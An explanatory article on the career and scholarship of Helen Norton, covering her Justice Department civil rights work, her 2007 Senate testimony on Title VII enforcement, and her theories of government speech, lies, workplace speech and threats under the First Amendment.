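# Helen Norton: civil rights lawyer and constitutional law scholar

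## From civil rights enforcement to a chair at Colorado

Helen Norton is an American lawyer who enforced federal job discrimination law at the U.S. Department of Justice and now holds the Rothgerber Chair in Constitutional Law at the University of Colorado. In 2016 and 2017, years before ChatGPT, she and her co-authors examined whether the First Amendment could cover speech produced by a machine, and people who write about AI and free speech cite her for that work.

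### Washington, 1989 to 2001

Norton earned her bachelor's degree from Stanford in 1986 and her law degree from Berkeley in 1989, according to *Helen Norton*, her entry in Justia's directory of lawyers. In *Five questions for Helen Norton*, she told the university newsletter CU Connections that she went to law school to become a public interest lawyer and that Thurgood Marshall was one of her inspirations. Her first job was a one-year fellowship in Washington on employment and civil rights law. The CV she posts at Colorado omits the fellowship and lists her at the National Partnership for Women and Families from 1989 to 1998, so the fellowship probably fell within those years. At the Partnership, an advocacy group formerly called the Women's Legal Defense Fund, she was a staff attorney and then director of legal and public policy. She worked on appeals and pressed Congress and federal agencies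 on employment and civil rights.

In 1998 she moved to the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division as counsel to its head, the Assistant Attorney General for Civil Rights. According to the division's newsletter, *Civil Rights Forum* (2000), she became acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General on August 28, 2000, and took the post in full on October 10. It was a political appointment and ended with the Clinton administration in January 2001, so she was a deputy for less than five months of her two to three years in the division.

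In each of the division's sections, career lawyers investigate and recommend suits, and political appointees decide whether to bring them. As a deputy, Norton was one of those appointees and supervised three sections on behalf of the division's head. The Coordination and Review Section helped other federal agencies apply civil rights law to the programs they funded, and in 2000 it was busy with a new presidential order on access for people who speak little English. The Educational Opportunities Section handled school cases, including decades-old desegregation orders. The Employment Litigation Section sued state and local governments for discriminating against their workers and job applicants.

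### Suing a government employer

Those suits rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids job discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex or religion. A federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), investigates and sues private employers. Congress assigned the Justice Department the suits against state and local governments, which employed more than 18 million people in 2007. In *Civil Rights Division Oversight*, her written statement to a Senate committee, Norton (2007) described the two kinds of suit the department can bring.

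A suit for an individual victim, under section 706 of the act, begins when the worker files a charge with the EEOC, which investigates. If the EEOC finds reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, it tries to bring the two sides to an agreement. If they can't agree, it refers the matter to the Civil Rights Division, which may sue or decline. Norton thought these cases were worth bringing partly because they let the division shape the law on new kinds of discrimination, and partly because private lawyers in small communities may be unable to take them.

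A pattern-or-practice suit under section 707 challenges an employer's systematic discrimination and can change conditions for a whole workforce at once. Some of these suits allege intentional discrimination, such as a city's consistent refusal to hire people of color. Others allege disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral job rule harms a protected group and does not predict performance. Norton gave the example of a suburban agency that considers only applicants who have lived in the suburb for at least a year. If the suburb is mostly white and the neighboring city is not, the rule excludes many nonwhite applicants who live close enough to do the job, even though a year's residence does not predict who would do it well.

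Norton argued that few private lawyers have the expertise or money for pattern-or-practice suits, so she cared a great deal about whether the department was filing any. Wan Kim, who headed the division in 2007, likewise described such cases as complex, slow and resource-intensive in his statement to the committee, *Civil Rights Division Oversight* (Kim, 2007).

### The 2007 testimony

By then Norton was a law professor, though she hadn't really planned to become one. She told CU Connections that when her Justice Department job ended, she thought it would be fun to teach for a while before returning to nonprofit or government practice. She accepted visiting posts at the law schools of Wyoming (2001) and Maryland (2002–07), and became less inclined to leave as she taught. She liked the students and the chance to think hard about important problems, and she wanted to contribute to the public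 service that state universities do.

On June 21, 2007, Norton testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee, which was investigating reports that George W. Bush's appointees had let party politics influence the Civil Rights Division's hiring and casework. She limited her testimony to Title VII and relied mostly on counts to compare the Bush administration with the previous one, in which she had served.

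| Title VII suits | Bush, January 2001 to June 2007 | Bush, same pace over eight years | Clinton, eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints filed | 39 | about 49 | nearly 90 |
| Complaints with pattern-or-practice claims | 13 | 16 to 17 | about 25 |
| Complaints with individual claims | 28 | about 35 | nearly 70 |
| Cases resolved | 46 | about 57 | about 85 |

Some complaints made both kinds of claim, so the middle rows add up to more than the first. Norton calculated the eight-year pace for filings but not for resolved cases, and the figure of 57 comes from applying her method to them. She told the senators that enforcement had fallen by about half, which is fair for complaints filed, but the drop in cases resolved is closer to a third. She cited the division's website for the Bush figures and gave no source for the Clinton ones.

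The types of claims had changed too. Only four of the 13 pattern-or-practice complaints filed under Bush included disparate impact claims, while the vast majority had under Clinton. In six and a half years, the division had not filed any individual national-origin claims for Latino workers. It had done less even though its employment section had more lawyers, averaging 35 or 36 under Bush compared with 30 or 31 under Clinton.

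Kim had already answered much of this before Norton spoke. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Civil Rights Division Oversight* (2009), Senator Benjamin Cardin told Kim that job discrimination filings had fallen by about half. Kim replied that he had authorized six pattern-or-practice suits in under two years as head of the division, compared with three in the last three years of the Clinton administration. One of the six, filed a month earlier, accused New York City of using written exams that screened out black and Hispanic applicants to its fire department.

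Kim's numbers and Norton's can both be right. If the division filed about 25 pattern-or-practice suits under Clinton but only three in his last three years, about 22 came in his first five. If it filed 13 under Bush and Kim authorized six, only about seven came in the nearly five years before Kim took over. The slump in these suits therefore seems to have started under Clinton, during the years Norton was in the division, and lasted until about 2005. That weakens her contrast between the administrations on this one measure, though she supervised the employment section only at the very end of the Clinton period, and cases this big take a long time to build. Kim's reply did not address the individual suits, which account for most of the fall in filings.

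Two former deputies from Republican administrations objected to the counting itself. Roger Clegg, who ran the Center for Equal Opportunity, an advocacy group, argued that Congress keeps giving the division new laws to enforce, that priorities legitimately differ between administrations, and that discrimination against black Americans was much less pervasive in 2007 than in 1967. Robert Driscoll, who had served under Bush, said his colleagues had deliberately set a stricter standard for filing suit. Their predecessors had lost almost $2 million in sanctions for overreaching in an employment case against Torrance, California, and the new team wanted to file only cases it could win.

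Norton conceded Clegg's point about 1967 but thought the comparison with 1997 mattered more, and she found it hard to believe that race discrimination had become half as big a problem in ten years. She said a shift in priorities didn't explain the numbers very well either, because nearly every category had shrunk. The exceptions were pattern-or-practice suits over religion and over discrimination against white men. Even individual religious claims had dropped, from at least 11 to two.

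She also partly answered Driscoll. The EEOC was sending the department between 200 and 500 cases a year in which it had already found reasonable cause, over 3,000 since 2001 by her estimate, and the division had brought 28 individual claims from them. Her estimate is near the top of what her annual range allows; the bottom of the range would give about 1,300. Either way, the division was suing in a tiny fraction of the cases available to it. She didn't give the same fraction for the Clinton years, when it may also have been small, with nearly 70 individual suits in eight years. A low rate alone can't show that the Bush lawyers were passing up cases they would have won.

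Her last complaint concerned two Supreme Court cases in which the department had argued against the EEOC's reading of Title VII. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear*, the EEOC considered each unequal paycheck a new act of discrimination. The department argued that the worker had to complain within 180 days of the original decision about her pay, and the Court agreed, five to four. In *Burlington Northern v. White*, which concerned retaliation against workers who report discrimination, the department wanted a narrower rule than the EEOC's, and eight justices rejected the narrower rule. Kim pointed out that the department had supported the worker in that case and differed only about the legal standard. Norton still saw the pattern as a retreat, because Congress had made the EEOC the lead agency on Title VII and the department was telling courts not to defer to it.

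### Colorado

Norton joined the University of Colorado's law faculty later that year. She was associate dean from 2011 to 2014, has held the Rothgerber Chair since 2016, and became a University Distinguished Professor in 2021. She wrote most of her scholarship during these years, including a 2019 book on the government's own speech.

She returned to federal work once, in 2008–09, when she led the review of the EEOC for President-elect Barack Obama's transition team. Her current faculty profile, University of Colorado School of Law's *Helen Norton*, wrongly lists the transition among the things she did before entering academia. Her CV and another university page, the University of Colorado's *Helen Norton*, correctly place it after her move to Colorado.

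Since 2020 she has also worked for Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, a former dean of her law school. In that job she worked on *Counterman v. Colorado*, a Supreme Court case about threats. The Knight First Amendment Institute's contributor biography, *Helen Norton*, lists her as special counsel on constitutional and civil rights, while the law school lists her as Deputy Solicitor General. Norton uses the second title in the employment section of her CV and combines the two further down, so her full title appears to be Deputy Solicitor General for Constitutional and Civil Rights. State AG Report, which tracks state attorneys general, listed Weiser's seat as open for the election of November 3, 2026, so the office will soon change hands.

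### "You Can't Ask (or Say) That"

While at Maryland, Norton published an article on a problem in enforcing discrimination law. Laws against discrimination regulate conduct, such as whom an employer hires, whom a landlord accepts, or who gets a loan. But as Norton (2003) observed in *You Can't Ask (or Say) That*, they also restrict what the people making those decisions may say. She distinguished laws that forbid questions, such as an employer asking applicants about a disability or their marital status, from laws that forbid statements of preference, such as a rental advertisement that turns away tenants of a certain race.

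The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and courts apply it to every level of government but not to private employers. A company that fires someone for a remark has not violated the First Amendment, though it may have broken another law. But when a legislature forbids an employer to ask a particular interview question, the government is limiting a private person's speech, and the employer can invoke the First Amendment against the legislature.

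Whether the employer wins depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is First Amendment coverage, which is whether the Free Speech Clause applies at all to a kind of expression. Much speech isn't covered. Two companies that agree to fix prices do so in words, for example, but no one expects antitrust law to pass a free speech test. The second is First Amendment protection, which is whether covered expression prevails over the particular rule that restricts it. Covered speech can still lose, as when a city stops someone from blasting a political speech through a loudspeaker at three in the morning.

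So there are two ways a court could uphold a ban on asking applicants whether they are pregnant. It might treat the question as a step in an act of discrimination, much like the price-fixers' agreement, and hold that the clause doesn't cover it. Or it might accept that the clause covers the question but uphold the ban anyway, perhaps under the commercial speech doctrine, which gives government more room to regulate advertising and similar speech than political speech. The Supreme Court partly took the second approach in 1973, when it let Pittsburgh stop newspapers from sorting help-wanted ads into columns for men and women because the hiring those ads proposed was itself illegal.

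Norton considered where the civil rights laws fit within commercial speech law and concluded that the speech they restrict may be characterized as outside the First Amendment's protection, provided that legislators draft the laws properly. The drafting matters because a rule against asking about pregnancy in a job interview is closely tied to a hiring decision, while a rule against mentioning pregnancy anywhere in the workplace would not be.

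Bernstein (2018) argued that officials who enforce discrimination law tend to neglect civil liberties, particularly free speech limits on their own power, citing detailed examples from federal, state and local agencies. This criticism concerns how officials behave, so it could be true even if Norton is right about what the Constitution permits. Norton (2020) returned to the subject in *Discrimination, the Speech That Enables It, and the First Amendment*, asking readers to imagine an interview for their dream job in which the hiring committee wants to know whether they are pregnant, HIV positive, or Muslim.

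## When the government itself speaks or lies

Norton's 2003 article dealt with laws that limit what private people may say. In 2004 she published the first of more than a dozen articles on the government's own speech. She drew on them for her 2019 book, *The Government's Speech and the Constitution*, and returned to its argument in a 2022 article for the University of Illinois Law Review, *A Framework for Thinking About the Government's Speech and the Constitution*.

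### A monument in a city park

A public park in Pleasant Grove, Utah, contained a Ten Commandments monument that a private group had donated. Summum, a small religious organization, offered the city a monument to its own Seven Aphorisms, and the city turned it down. Summum would have had a strong case if the park's monuments were private speech, because government generally may not favor one private speaker's viewpoint over another's. But in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against Summum, and every justice agreed that the city was expressing itself when it chose monuments for its park, even donated ones.

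That result rests on the government speech doctrine, which lets a government speaking for itself choose its own viewpoint without violating the Free Speech Clause. Some such rule is unavoidable. Norton's book begins, "Governments must speak in order to govern," and a court could hardly make a health department that warns against smoking give cigarette makers equal time. But the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to trademarks in 2017 and, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes, to a Boston flagpole that the city regularly let private groups use.

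If the Free Speech Clause doesn't require the government to be neutral, something else has to limit what it says. The Court usually leaves people who dislike an official message to seek change through elections, as Norton explained in *Government Speech and Political Courage*, an essay on the 2015 fight over South Carolina's Confederate flag. Norton agrees that nobody has a First Amendment right to silence the government over a disagreement. But a city's monument can comply with the Free Speech Clause and still violate the Establishment Clause, which forbids government to establish a religion, as the Court acknowledged in *Summum*. Norton asks which other parts of the Constitution limit official speech in the same way, and when.

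She thinks the question matters because government is unlike any other speaker. It can coerce people, has a lot of money, knows things nobody else knows, and speaks in many roles, from employer to military commander. Norton (2020), in *The Government’s Speech and Why It Matters*, used public health to show both the value and the danger of government speech. The Surgeon General's 1964 report on cigarettes changed how Americans thought about smoking. The office's 1986 report on AIDS was also admirable, but it followed years of federal silence that delayed a campaign to prevent the disease.

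### Who is speaking?

A court has to know whose speech is at issue before it can choose the right rules, and this can be hard to tell when government pays private people to speak or gives them space to do so. In *The Measure of Government Speech* (2008), Norton started from the premise that people judge a claim partly by who makes it. A patient, for example, may trust a doctor's advice more than a politician's. An agency that speaks through a doctor without saying so benefits from the doctor's credibility and escapes blame, since voters can't punish it for a message they don't know it sent. Norton would therefore let government use the government speech doctrine as a defense only if the audience can tell, when it receives the message, that the government is the speaker. Her book calls this the transparency principle.

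In *Noticing the Government's Voice and Pondering Its Implications*, a long review of the book, Jacobs (2021) explains how the principle would work in court. Judges would presume that a message is government speech if it carries an express label naming the government as its source, and would otherwise presume that the government can't use the government speech defense. Norton thinks labels would put almost no burden on the government. She would also bar it from using fake social media accounts or deepfakes to conceal that it is the speaker.

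Two Supreme Court decisions fail her test. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld a rule that stopped staff at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion. Patients couldn't tell that the restriction came from the federal government and might have assumed they were hearing their doctor's full professional opinion. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the government directed a beef advertising campaign and made cattle producers pay for it. The ads were labeled "Funded by America's Beef Producers", so viewers couldn't tell from them that the government was involved. The Court thought it was enough that published regulations disclosed the government's role, which Norton called an insider's view of accountability.

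Jacobs finds the principle convincing but doubts that the Court will adopt it soon. She also points out that it helps only when the government's role is hidden. Visitors to Pleasant Grove's park already knew whose park it was. In a 2015 case about specialty license plates, everyone knew that Texas issued the plates, but the justices still split five to four over whether the designs were government speech. Texas offered more than 300 designs and had rejected one with a Confederate flag. Norton calls this a hard case and sides with Texas. Jacobs suspects that this is because Norton sees free speech mainly as a way for citizens to take part in democracy as equals, while the dissenting justices saw it mainly as freedom from government control. That seems right, at least for the plates, since people can know that Texas is involved and still disagree about whether the plates add up to one official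 message or hundreds of private ones.

### Public employees

The same principle led Norton to criticize *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo questioning the truth of a sworn statement that police had used to get a search warrant, and said his superiors punished him for it. The Court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, on the view that the government pays for that speech and may control it.

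Norton attacked the *Garcetti* ruling in *Constraining Public Employee Speech* (2009) and again in the book. Under the ruling, an inspector whose job is to report safety violations has less protection for reporting them than for writing to a newspaper about them. Norton would let government control its workers' speech as its own only when it hired them specifically to deliver a viewpoint that the public can recognize as the government's. That would cover a press secretary but not Ceballos. For other employees, courts would return to an older test that weighs the value of the speech against the disruption it causes at work. Whistleblowers could still lose, but a judge would have to consider what the public gained from hearing them.

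### Which right does the speech harm?

Once it is clear that the government is speaking, Norton asks three questions about the speech. Did it change people's choices or opportunities in a way that would be unconstitutional if the government had done it by law? Did it treat people as outsiders or inferiors because of who they are or what they believe? Did the government speak for a reason that the Constitution forbids? A yes to any of these shows a constitutional violation only if a particular provision rules out that harm or motive, and people who read the provision differently will reach different answers. In an interview with CU Connections, she gave three examples of government speech that violates the Constitution: lies that deprive people of liberty, hateful speech that violates equal protection, and threats that silence critics.

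The government can use lies to do what the Constitution would not allow it to do directly. Norton examined such cases in *The Government's Lies and the Constitution* (2015) and summarized her view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What the Constitution Can—and Can't—Do About the Government's Lies* (2022). Her examples include police who get into a house by falsely claiming to have a warrant, officers who tell a mother she will lose her child unless she gives up her rights to silence and a lawyer, and prosecutors who send witnesses fake subpoenas threatening fines and prison.

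Courts have accepted this reasoning in some criminal cases, but Norton admits there is little precedent elsewhere. She asks whether officials would violate the Due Process Clause if they lied to put someone on a no-fly list, misstated the medical risks of abortion, or announced a false hurricane threat that led to deaths. She doesn't insist on an answer to any of these, because people will disagree about whether the lie caused the loss. The no-fly list looks like the easiest case, since the lie leads directly to a ban on one person's travel, while a false hurricane warning causes harm through the decisions of thousands of people.

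Carlos Moore, a black lawyer in Mississippi, worked as a city prosecutor in courtrooms that displayed the state flag, which then included the Confederate battle emblem. He challenged the flag under the Equal Protection Clause. As Nelson Tebbe recounts in Balkinization's *Government Speech and the Market Metaphor* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed the case on the ground that equal protection concerns how government treats people, not what message it sends them. No court challenge to an official display of the Confederate flag had succeeded by the time Norton's book came out.

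Norton faulted the court for ignoring motive. If Mississippi chose the flag to demean black citizens, she argued, that purpose might violate the Equal Protection Clause even if nobody could prove a concrete effect. Jacobs replied that readers need to know how unusual it is to judge speech by its motive, because the Constitution flatly forbids punishing private speakers merely for the thoughts behind their words. Norton does have grounds for treating the government differently because, as Norton (2018) observed in *Government Lies and the Press Clause*, it has no First Amendment rights of its own, so limiting its speech doesn't take away anyone's freedom of speech. That answers an objection, but she still has to show that the Equal Protection Clause applies to words alone, and she concludes only that the government's speech "sometimes" violates it.

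The Supreme Court has since made her case harder to make. The best precedent for treating an insulting official message as an injury came from religion cases, in which courts asked whether the government had endorsed a faith and so made others feel like outsiders. In 2019 the justices let a large cross stand on public land, and two of them said that people who are merely offended by such a display shouldn't be able to sue. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Court said that it had abandoned this endorsement test.

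**Threats.** In the 1950s and 1960s, Mississippi's Sovereignty Commission, a state agency, tried to silence civil rights workers by falsely telling their employers, families and neighbors that they had committed crimes and other misconduct. Norton thinks speech like this can violate the Free Speech Clause when it silences people as effectively as a law would. The courts come closest to her view on this kind of speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA to pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The ruling doesn't show that the Court has adopted Norton's framework, since the Court had already condemned similar pressure on booksellers in 1963.

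It is often hard to prove that government pressure caused a private company to restrict speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, social media users said federal officials had pressured platforms to remove their posts. The Court dismissed the case because the users hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. Schiller (2025) describes how a government that can't punish campus protesters for their speech could threaten private universities, which the First Amendment does not bind, until they punish the protesters themselves.

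### Remedies in and out of court

When a court finds a violation, ordinary legal remedies can work. In *Remedies and the Government's Constitutionally Harmful Speech*, Norton (2018) argued that judges can order officials to take down or stop unconstitutional speech. They can also award damages when a lie leads to wrongful imprisonment or a threat causes someone to lose a job. When the injury is hard to value in money, a small symbolic award or a formal declaration that the government broke the law can still shame the government and discourage it from doing the same thing again.

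These remedies require a plaintiff who lost a particular right, and many of the worst official lies leave no such plaintiff. The Johnson and Nixon administrations misled the whole country about what the United States was doing in Vietnam. Norton concedes that "the government's most catastrophic lies may be those especially resistant to redress." For such lies, she looks to politics and legislation. Legislatures can protect whistleblowers, censure or impeach officials, and pass narrow bans on official deceit. Illinois, for instance, forbids police to lie about evidence when they question minors. Reporters can also expose lies, and voters can punish the officials responsible.

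One objection is that voters are a poor check on lies meant to mislead them. *Rethinking the Government Speech Doctrine, Post-Trump*, an article from the Illinois symposium on Norton's book, makes this argument about the Trump presidency, in which many official statements were meant to influence how the public governs itself. Nathan Cortez, who studies how agencies control information, nevertheless concluded that only political and practical responses are reliable. Norton replied that courts and litigants have an important role, but so does everyone else. She didn't say how courts could address the diffuse lies that most worried Cortez.

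### The Balkinization symposium

Cortez and Tebbe were two of the nine scholars who discussed the book in *Symposium on Helen Norton, The Government's Speech and the Constitution* (2020), on the constitutional law blog Balkinization. Most admired it, but several doubted that it would change what judges do. Norton quoted and answered many of their objections in *The Government’s Speech and Its Complexities* (2020).

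Frederick Schauer found it peculiar to single out the government's speech when speech is only a small part of what government does. Norton agreed that official speech is neither the only threat to constitutional rights nor the worst, but argued that courts underestimate it. The Mississippi flag case supports her, because the judges dismissed Moore's claim by distinguishing the government's treatment of people from its messages.

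Richard Schragger wondered whether much of the project was "doomed", since most of the justices seemed to think that speech always trumps equality. Norton said she didn't know whether the Court could be persuaded, but that litigants, officials and the public could also use her framework. Tebbe thought the book paid too little attention to efforts outside court. Its last chapter covers them, but his complaint looks stronger in hindsight, because Mississippi's legislature retired the state flag without a court order in June 2020, three months after the symposium.

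Caroline Mala Corbin applied the framework to public school teachers who refuse to use transgender students' pronouns. She concluded that a school can discipline such a teacher and might violate the Equal Protection Clause if it doesn't. Norton welcomed the analysis, though one of Corbin's two arguments for discipline relies on *Garcetti*, the ruling Norton wants to narrow. The other uses the older balancing test. In a similar dispute in 2021, a federal appeals court rejected both arguments and ruled for a professor at a public university in Ohio.

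Chafetz (2020), in *Who is The Government?*, found it hard to draw the line between government and private speech for members of Congress. Members at a hearing are officials doing their jobs, but they often attack government policy, and a colleague may contradict them a minute later, so it seems odd to say that any of them speaks for the government. Norton leaned toward calling what they say government speech anyway, because their office gives their words reach and the power to hurt. The Constitution shields legislators from lawsuits over such speech, so others have to provide the remedy, as the Senate did when it censured Joseph McCarthy in 1954.

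Graber (2020), in *Extraordinary and Ordinary Government Speech*, pointed out that a state may not declare itself a Lutheran commonwealth but may apparently propose a constitutional amendment that would make it one, which would leave Jews or Catholics who live there feeling just as excluded. Norton agreed with Graber that this loophole exists and that the only cure may be a public committed to basic constitutional values. The loophole weakens her argument about hateful speech much more than the rest of her theory, because an official can rephrase an insult as a proposed amendment, but doing so would not help a police officer who lies about having a warrant to get into a house.

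## Lies, listeners and fear in private speech

Unlike the government, a private liar has First Amendment rights, and in 2012 the Supreme Court had to decide how far they go.

### A medal he never won

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, introduced himself at a 2007 meeting as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 punished anyone who "falsely represents himself or herself" to have received a military decoration, as quoted in Oxford University Press' *United States v. Alvarez*. The act applied even if nobody believed the claim or lost anything by it. The Supreme Court struck it down, six to three. All nine justices agreed that the government may punish some lies, but no majority agreed on how to determine which ones.

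Norton (2012), in *Lies and the Constitution*, defines a lie as a factual claim that the speaker knows is false, or makes recklessly, and wants the listener to believe. She would presume that the First Amendment protects lies, so the government would usually need a compelling reason and a narrowly written law to punish one. Some lies do good, such as those that comfort the sick. Punishing others would scare honest people who might have their facts wrong, or would give officials too much power.

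She would relax the presumption for lies about verifiable facts that the speaker personally knows, and Alvarez knew whether he had a medal. Even then, she thinks the law should target two kinds of harm. The first is financial or similarly tangible harm to the listener, as when an employer hires a man for a war record he invented. The second is harm to public trust, which she would count only when the lie demonstrably matters to a high-stakes decision in a confined setting. A boast at a water board meeting doesn't obviously cause either harm. In 2013 Congress passed a replacement law that punishes lies about medals only when the liar seeks money or another tangible benefit, which is close to the first half of Norton's proposal.

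### Why protect a worthless lie?

Alvarez won even though his own lawyer conceded that the act neither punished nor discouraged any valuable speech. That is hard to explain with a positive theory of free speech, which protects speech for the good it does, such as helping people govern themselves, learn, or make their own choices. Justice Kennedy's opinion for four justices relied on a negative theory, which protects speech because government cannot be trusted to control it. He reasoned that if government could punish this lie, it could list subjects on which lying is a crime, and he invoked the Ministry of Truth from Orwell's *1984*. In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer worried that prosecutors would enforce the act selectively. They might charge a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero and ignore the same lie from someone they liked.

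In *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies*, Norton (2022) agreed that government often deserves this distrust but wanted courts to ask whether it is deserved in the case before them. Courts would consider whether officials gain by silencing the speaker, whether officials are intolerant of the idea or badly informed about the danger, and whether the law lets them punish whomever they choose. She thinks negative theory should carry less weight if the answers are no, or if listeners have more to fear from a powerful private speaker than from the government.

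If courts always assume the worst of officials, elected governments can't deal with serious problems. Norton complained that judges tend to hide this consequence by exaggerating how easily people can answer a lie or walk away from it, or by playing down the damage it does. Breyer, for example, assumed that lies within families often do little harm. Norton cited the legal scholar Jill Hasday, who has documented serious physical and financial injuries from lies between intimates.

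A common objection, according to *Rereading Alvarez*, is that a government with the power to punish lies is one step from a Ministry of Truth. The Supreme Court gave a more careful version in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's rules for signs. The majority said that innocent motives were not enough when a law singles out certain content, because future officials might use that law to suppress speech they dislike. This is a difficulty for Norton's approach, since a judge who finds no sign of bad faith today can't know who will enforce the law in ten years.

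Her best answer is to limit what the law covers. In *Alvarez* all nine justices approved of laws against impersonating a police officer and against lying to federal officials about official business. Those laws cover particular subjects or audiences, and they punish lies meant to benefit the liar by changing what the listener does. Norton would add laws against lies about voting procedures. Even a partisan official could do little to abuse a law against giving out the wrong election date, because anyone can look up the date.

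A broad ban on disinformation would be much easier to abuse. According to *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?*, five justices in *Alvarez* thought even deliberate lies about subjects like history, religion and social science are generally protected, and the Court had earlier protected deliberate lies about the government. Norton doesn't defend such a ban, so the objection about abuse is strongest against laws she would also reject.

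### The model of advertising

Free speech law already lets government routinely police falsehood in advertising. Until the 1970s the Supreme Court gave ordinary advertising no First Amendment protection. In 1976 it ruled for consumers who had challenged a Virginia law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. It did so largely because people need to know prices in order to shop.

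The commercial speech doctrine grew out of that reasoning. Under the doctrine, the Constitution protects advertising because it informs buyers, so the government may ban commercial claims that are false or misleading. It can usually do so without showing that the advertiser knew a claim was false, since an honest mistake misleads buyers just as much. Buyers also can't easily protect themselves, because the seller knows much more about the product.

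Norton wants courts to reason this way in more places. Under her listener-centered approach, whether the law should protect or regulate speech depends on what serves the people who receive it. In *Powerful Speakers and Their Listeners*, Norton (2019) limited the approach to settings outside public discourse where the speaker has more information or power than the listener. There, she argued, the government may forbid speakers to lie to or coerce their listeners, and may require truthful disclosures. Courts already accept much of this for lawyers and doctors, and she proposed extending it to employers and to those who provide services to women seeking reproductive health care. The approach would not apply to a politician's campaign speech, even if the politician knows more than the voters, because that speech is public discourse.

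The approach rests on a positive theory because it relies on the listener's interest in learning the truth and choosing freely. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) makes a related proposal for commercial speech, that courts should again rely on the interests of human consumers instead of those of corporate speakers. But the Supreme Court has been moving away from both approaches. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices, and declined to treat professional speech, one of the two settings Norton had counted as precedent, as a separate category with less protection.

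In 2021 she applied the approach to manipulation by online platforms. Manipulation covertly exploits a weakness in how people make decisions, whereas lying gives them false information and coercion leaves them no acceptable choice. A manipulative website might wear users down until they click "agree", even if every word on the page is true. Norton argued that government has a strong enough interest in preventing this to justify suitably narrow rules. Many such rules might not raise a free speech issue, because the layout of a website may be conduct rather than speech. If a court does treat it as speech, the logic of the commercial speech doctrine would let government restrict manipulation of customers along with deception. Manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, since most advertising appeals to some weakness.

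### What the boss says about overtime

Norton developed the approach most fully for the workplace. In *Truth and Lies in the Workplace*, Norton (2016) pointed out that employers control their workers' livelihoods and know more than workers do about pay, the company's prospects, and the law. She concluded that government may forbid employers to lie about these things when the lie threatens to coerce or manipulate workers' choices, and may require employers to disclose verifiable facts.

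Suppose a warehouse worker earns $800 for a 40-hour week and regularly works 50 hours. The manager says that nobody on a salary gets overtime. Federal law generally requires time and a half after 40 hours, and a salary alone doesn't exempt a warehouse worker, so the company owes $300 a week for the extra ten hours. The worker has no reason to doubt the manager and never complains. Inspectors can visit only a small fraction of workplaces, so without a complaint the overtime law does nothing for this worker.

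If a court considered only the speaker, it might treat the manager's remark as speech about labor policy, a matter of public concern, and protect it strongly. Norton would have the court ask what the worker needs to make a decision. The state could then punish the false statement and require a poster with the correct rule. The manager could still say that overtime laws are foolish and should be repealed, because that is an opinion.

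Even a poster requirement is less legally secure than it sounds. In 2011 the National Labor Relations Board told employers to display a notice of workers' rights to join or not join a union. A federal appeals court rejected the rule in 2013, relying on a statute that protects employer speech and on First Amendment cases about forced expression. The court later disowned some of that reasoning. In *Truth, Lies, and Power at Work*, Estlund (2017) thought it absurd to compare displaying an accurate notice of about 1.3 square feet to making someone salute the flag.

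Estlund, a labor law scholar at New York University, agreed with Norton that the Constitution should allow these laws. She was less sure how much existing law supports them. Workers are an especially captive audience, yet when she wrote, employers could fire them for refusing to attend anti-union speeches. Courts do consider workers' economic dependence when deciding whether an employer's prediction is really a threat, but letting government punish false statements of fact would go much further. The Supreme Court has also repeatedly rejected the idea of restricting some people's speech to give others a louder voice.

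That last line of cases seems easier to answer than Estlund suggests, because those cases concern political campaigns, where the speech is public and the audience can hear from the other side. A rule against misstating overtime law would not limit the employer's political influence. Her other example, an employer who tells workers that they are independent contractors and not employees, is more awkward. Sometimes this is a lie, but the legal tests depend on many facts, and companies and agencies disagree in good faith about the result. An agency that punished the company's view as a misrepresentation would be punishing one side of a legal dispute. Norton's limit to objectively verifiable facts should exclude such disputes, but it would also exclude some of the most harmful deception.

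### Counterman v. Colorado

Over about two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to C.W., a musician in Colorado he had never met. Some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She blocked him repeatedly, but he opened new accounts. She stopped walking alone and canceled performances. Colorado convicted him of stalking. The prosecution had to show that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, but not that he understood they were threatening.

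The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2023. The First Amendment does not protect true threats, but the Court held that the state must also prove a culpable mental state, meaning the knowledge, intent or recklessness that the law sometimes requires to hold a speaker liable. (Such requirements are awkward to apply to AI because they depend on the speaker having a mind.) For threats, recklessness is enough. The speaker must have consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the target would take the words as a threat of violence.

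Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, based the rule on the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech for fear of punishment. A speaker might misjudge how a joke will sound, expect a court to get it wrong, or worry about legal costs, and so "swallow words that are in fact not true threats." The Court had required proof of knowledge or recklessness in libel suits by public officials for the same reason. For threats, it required only recklessness because a stricter rule would make them too hard to punish, and because someone who knowingly risks making a threat is morally to blame.

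Norton served on the team that represented Colorado, which she disclosed when she criticized the decision. Norton (2025) argued in *Fear and Free Speech* that the majority described in detail how fear of the law silences speakers but said nothing comparable about how fear of violence silences their targets. C.W., for example, canceled her concerts. In one survey, 37 percent of women journalists who reported threats, harassment or attacks said they avoided certain stories. In another, more than a third of local election officials said they knew of colleagues who had quit at least partly out of fear. Answering back, the usual remedy for bad speech, often makes a stalker's behavior worse.

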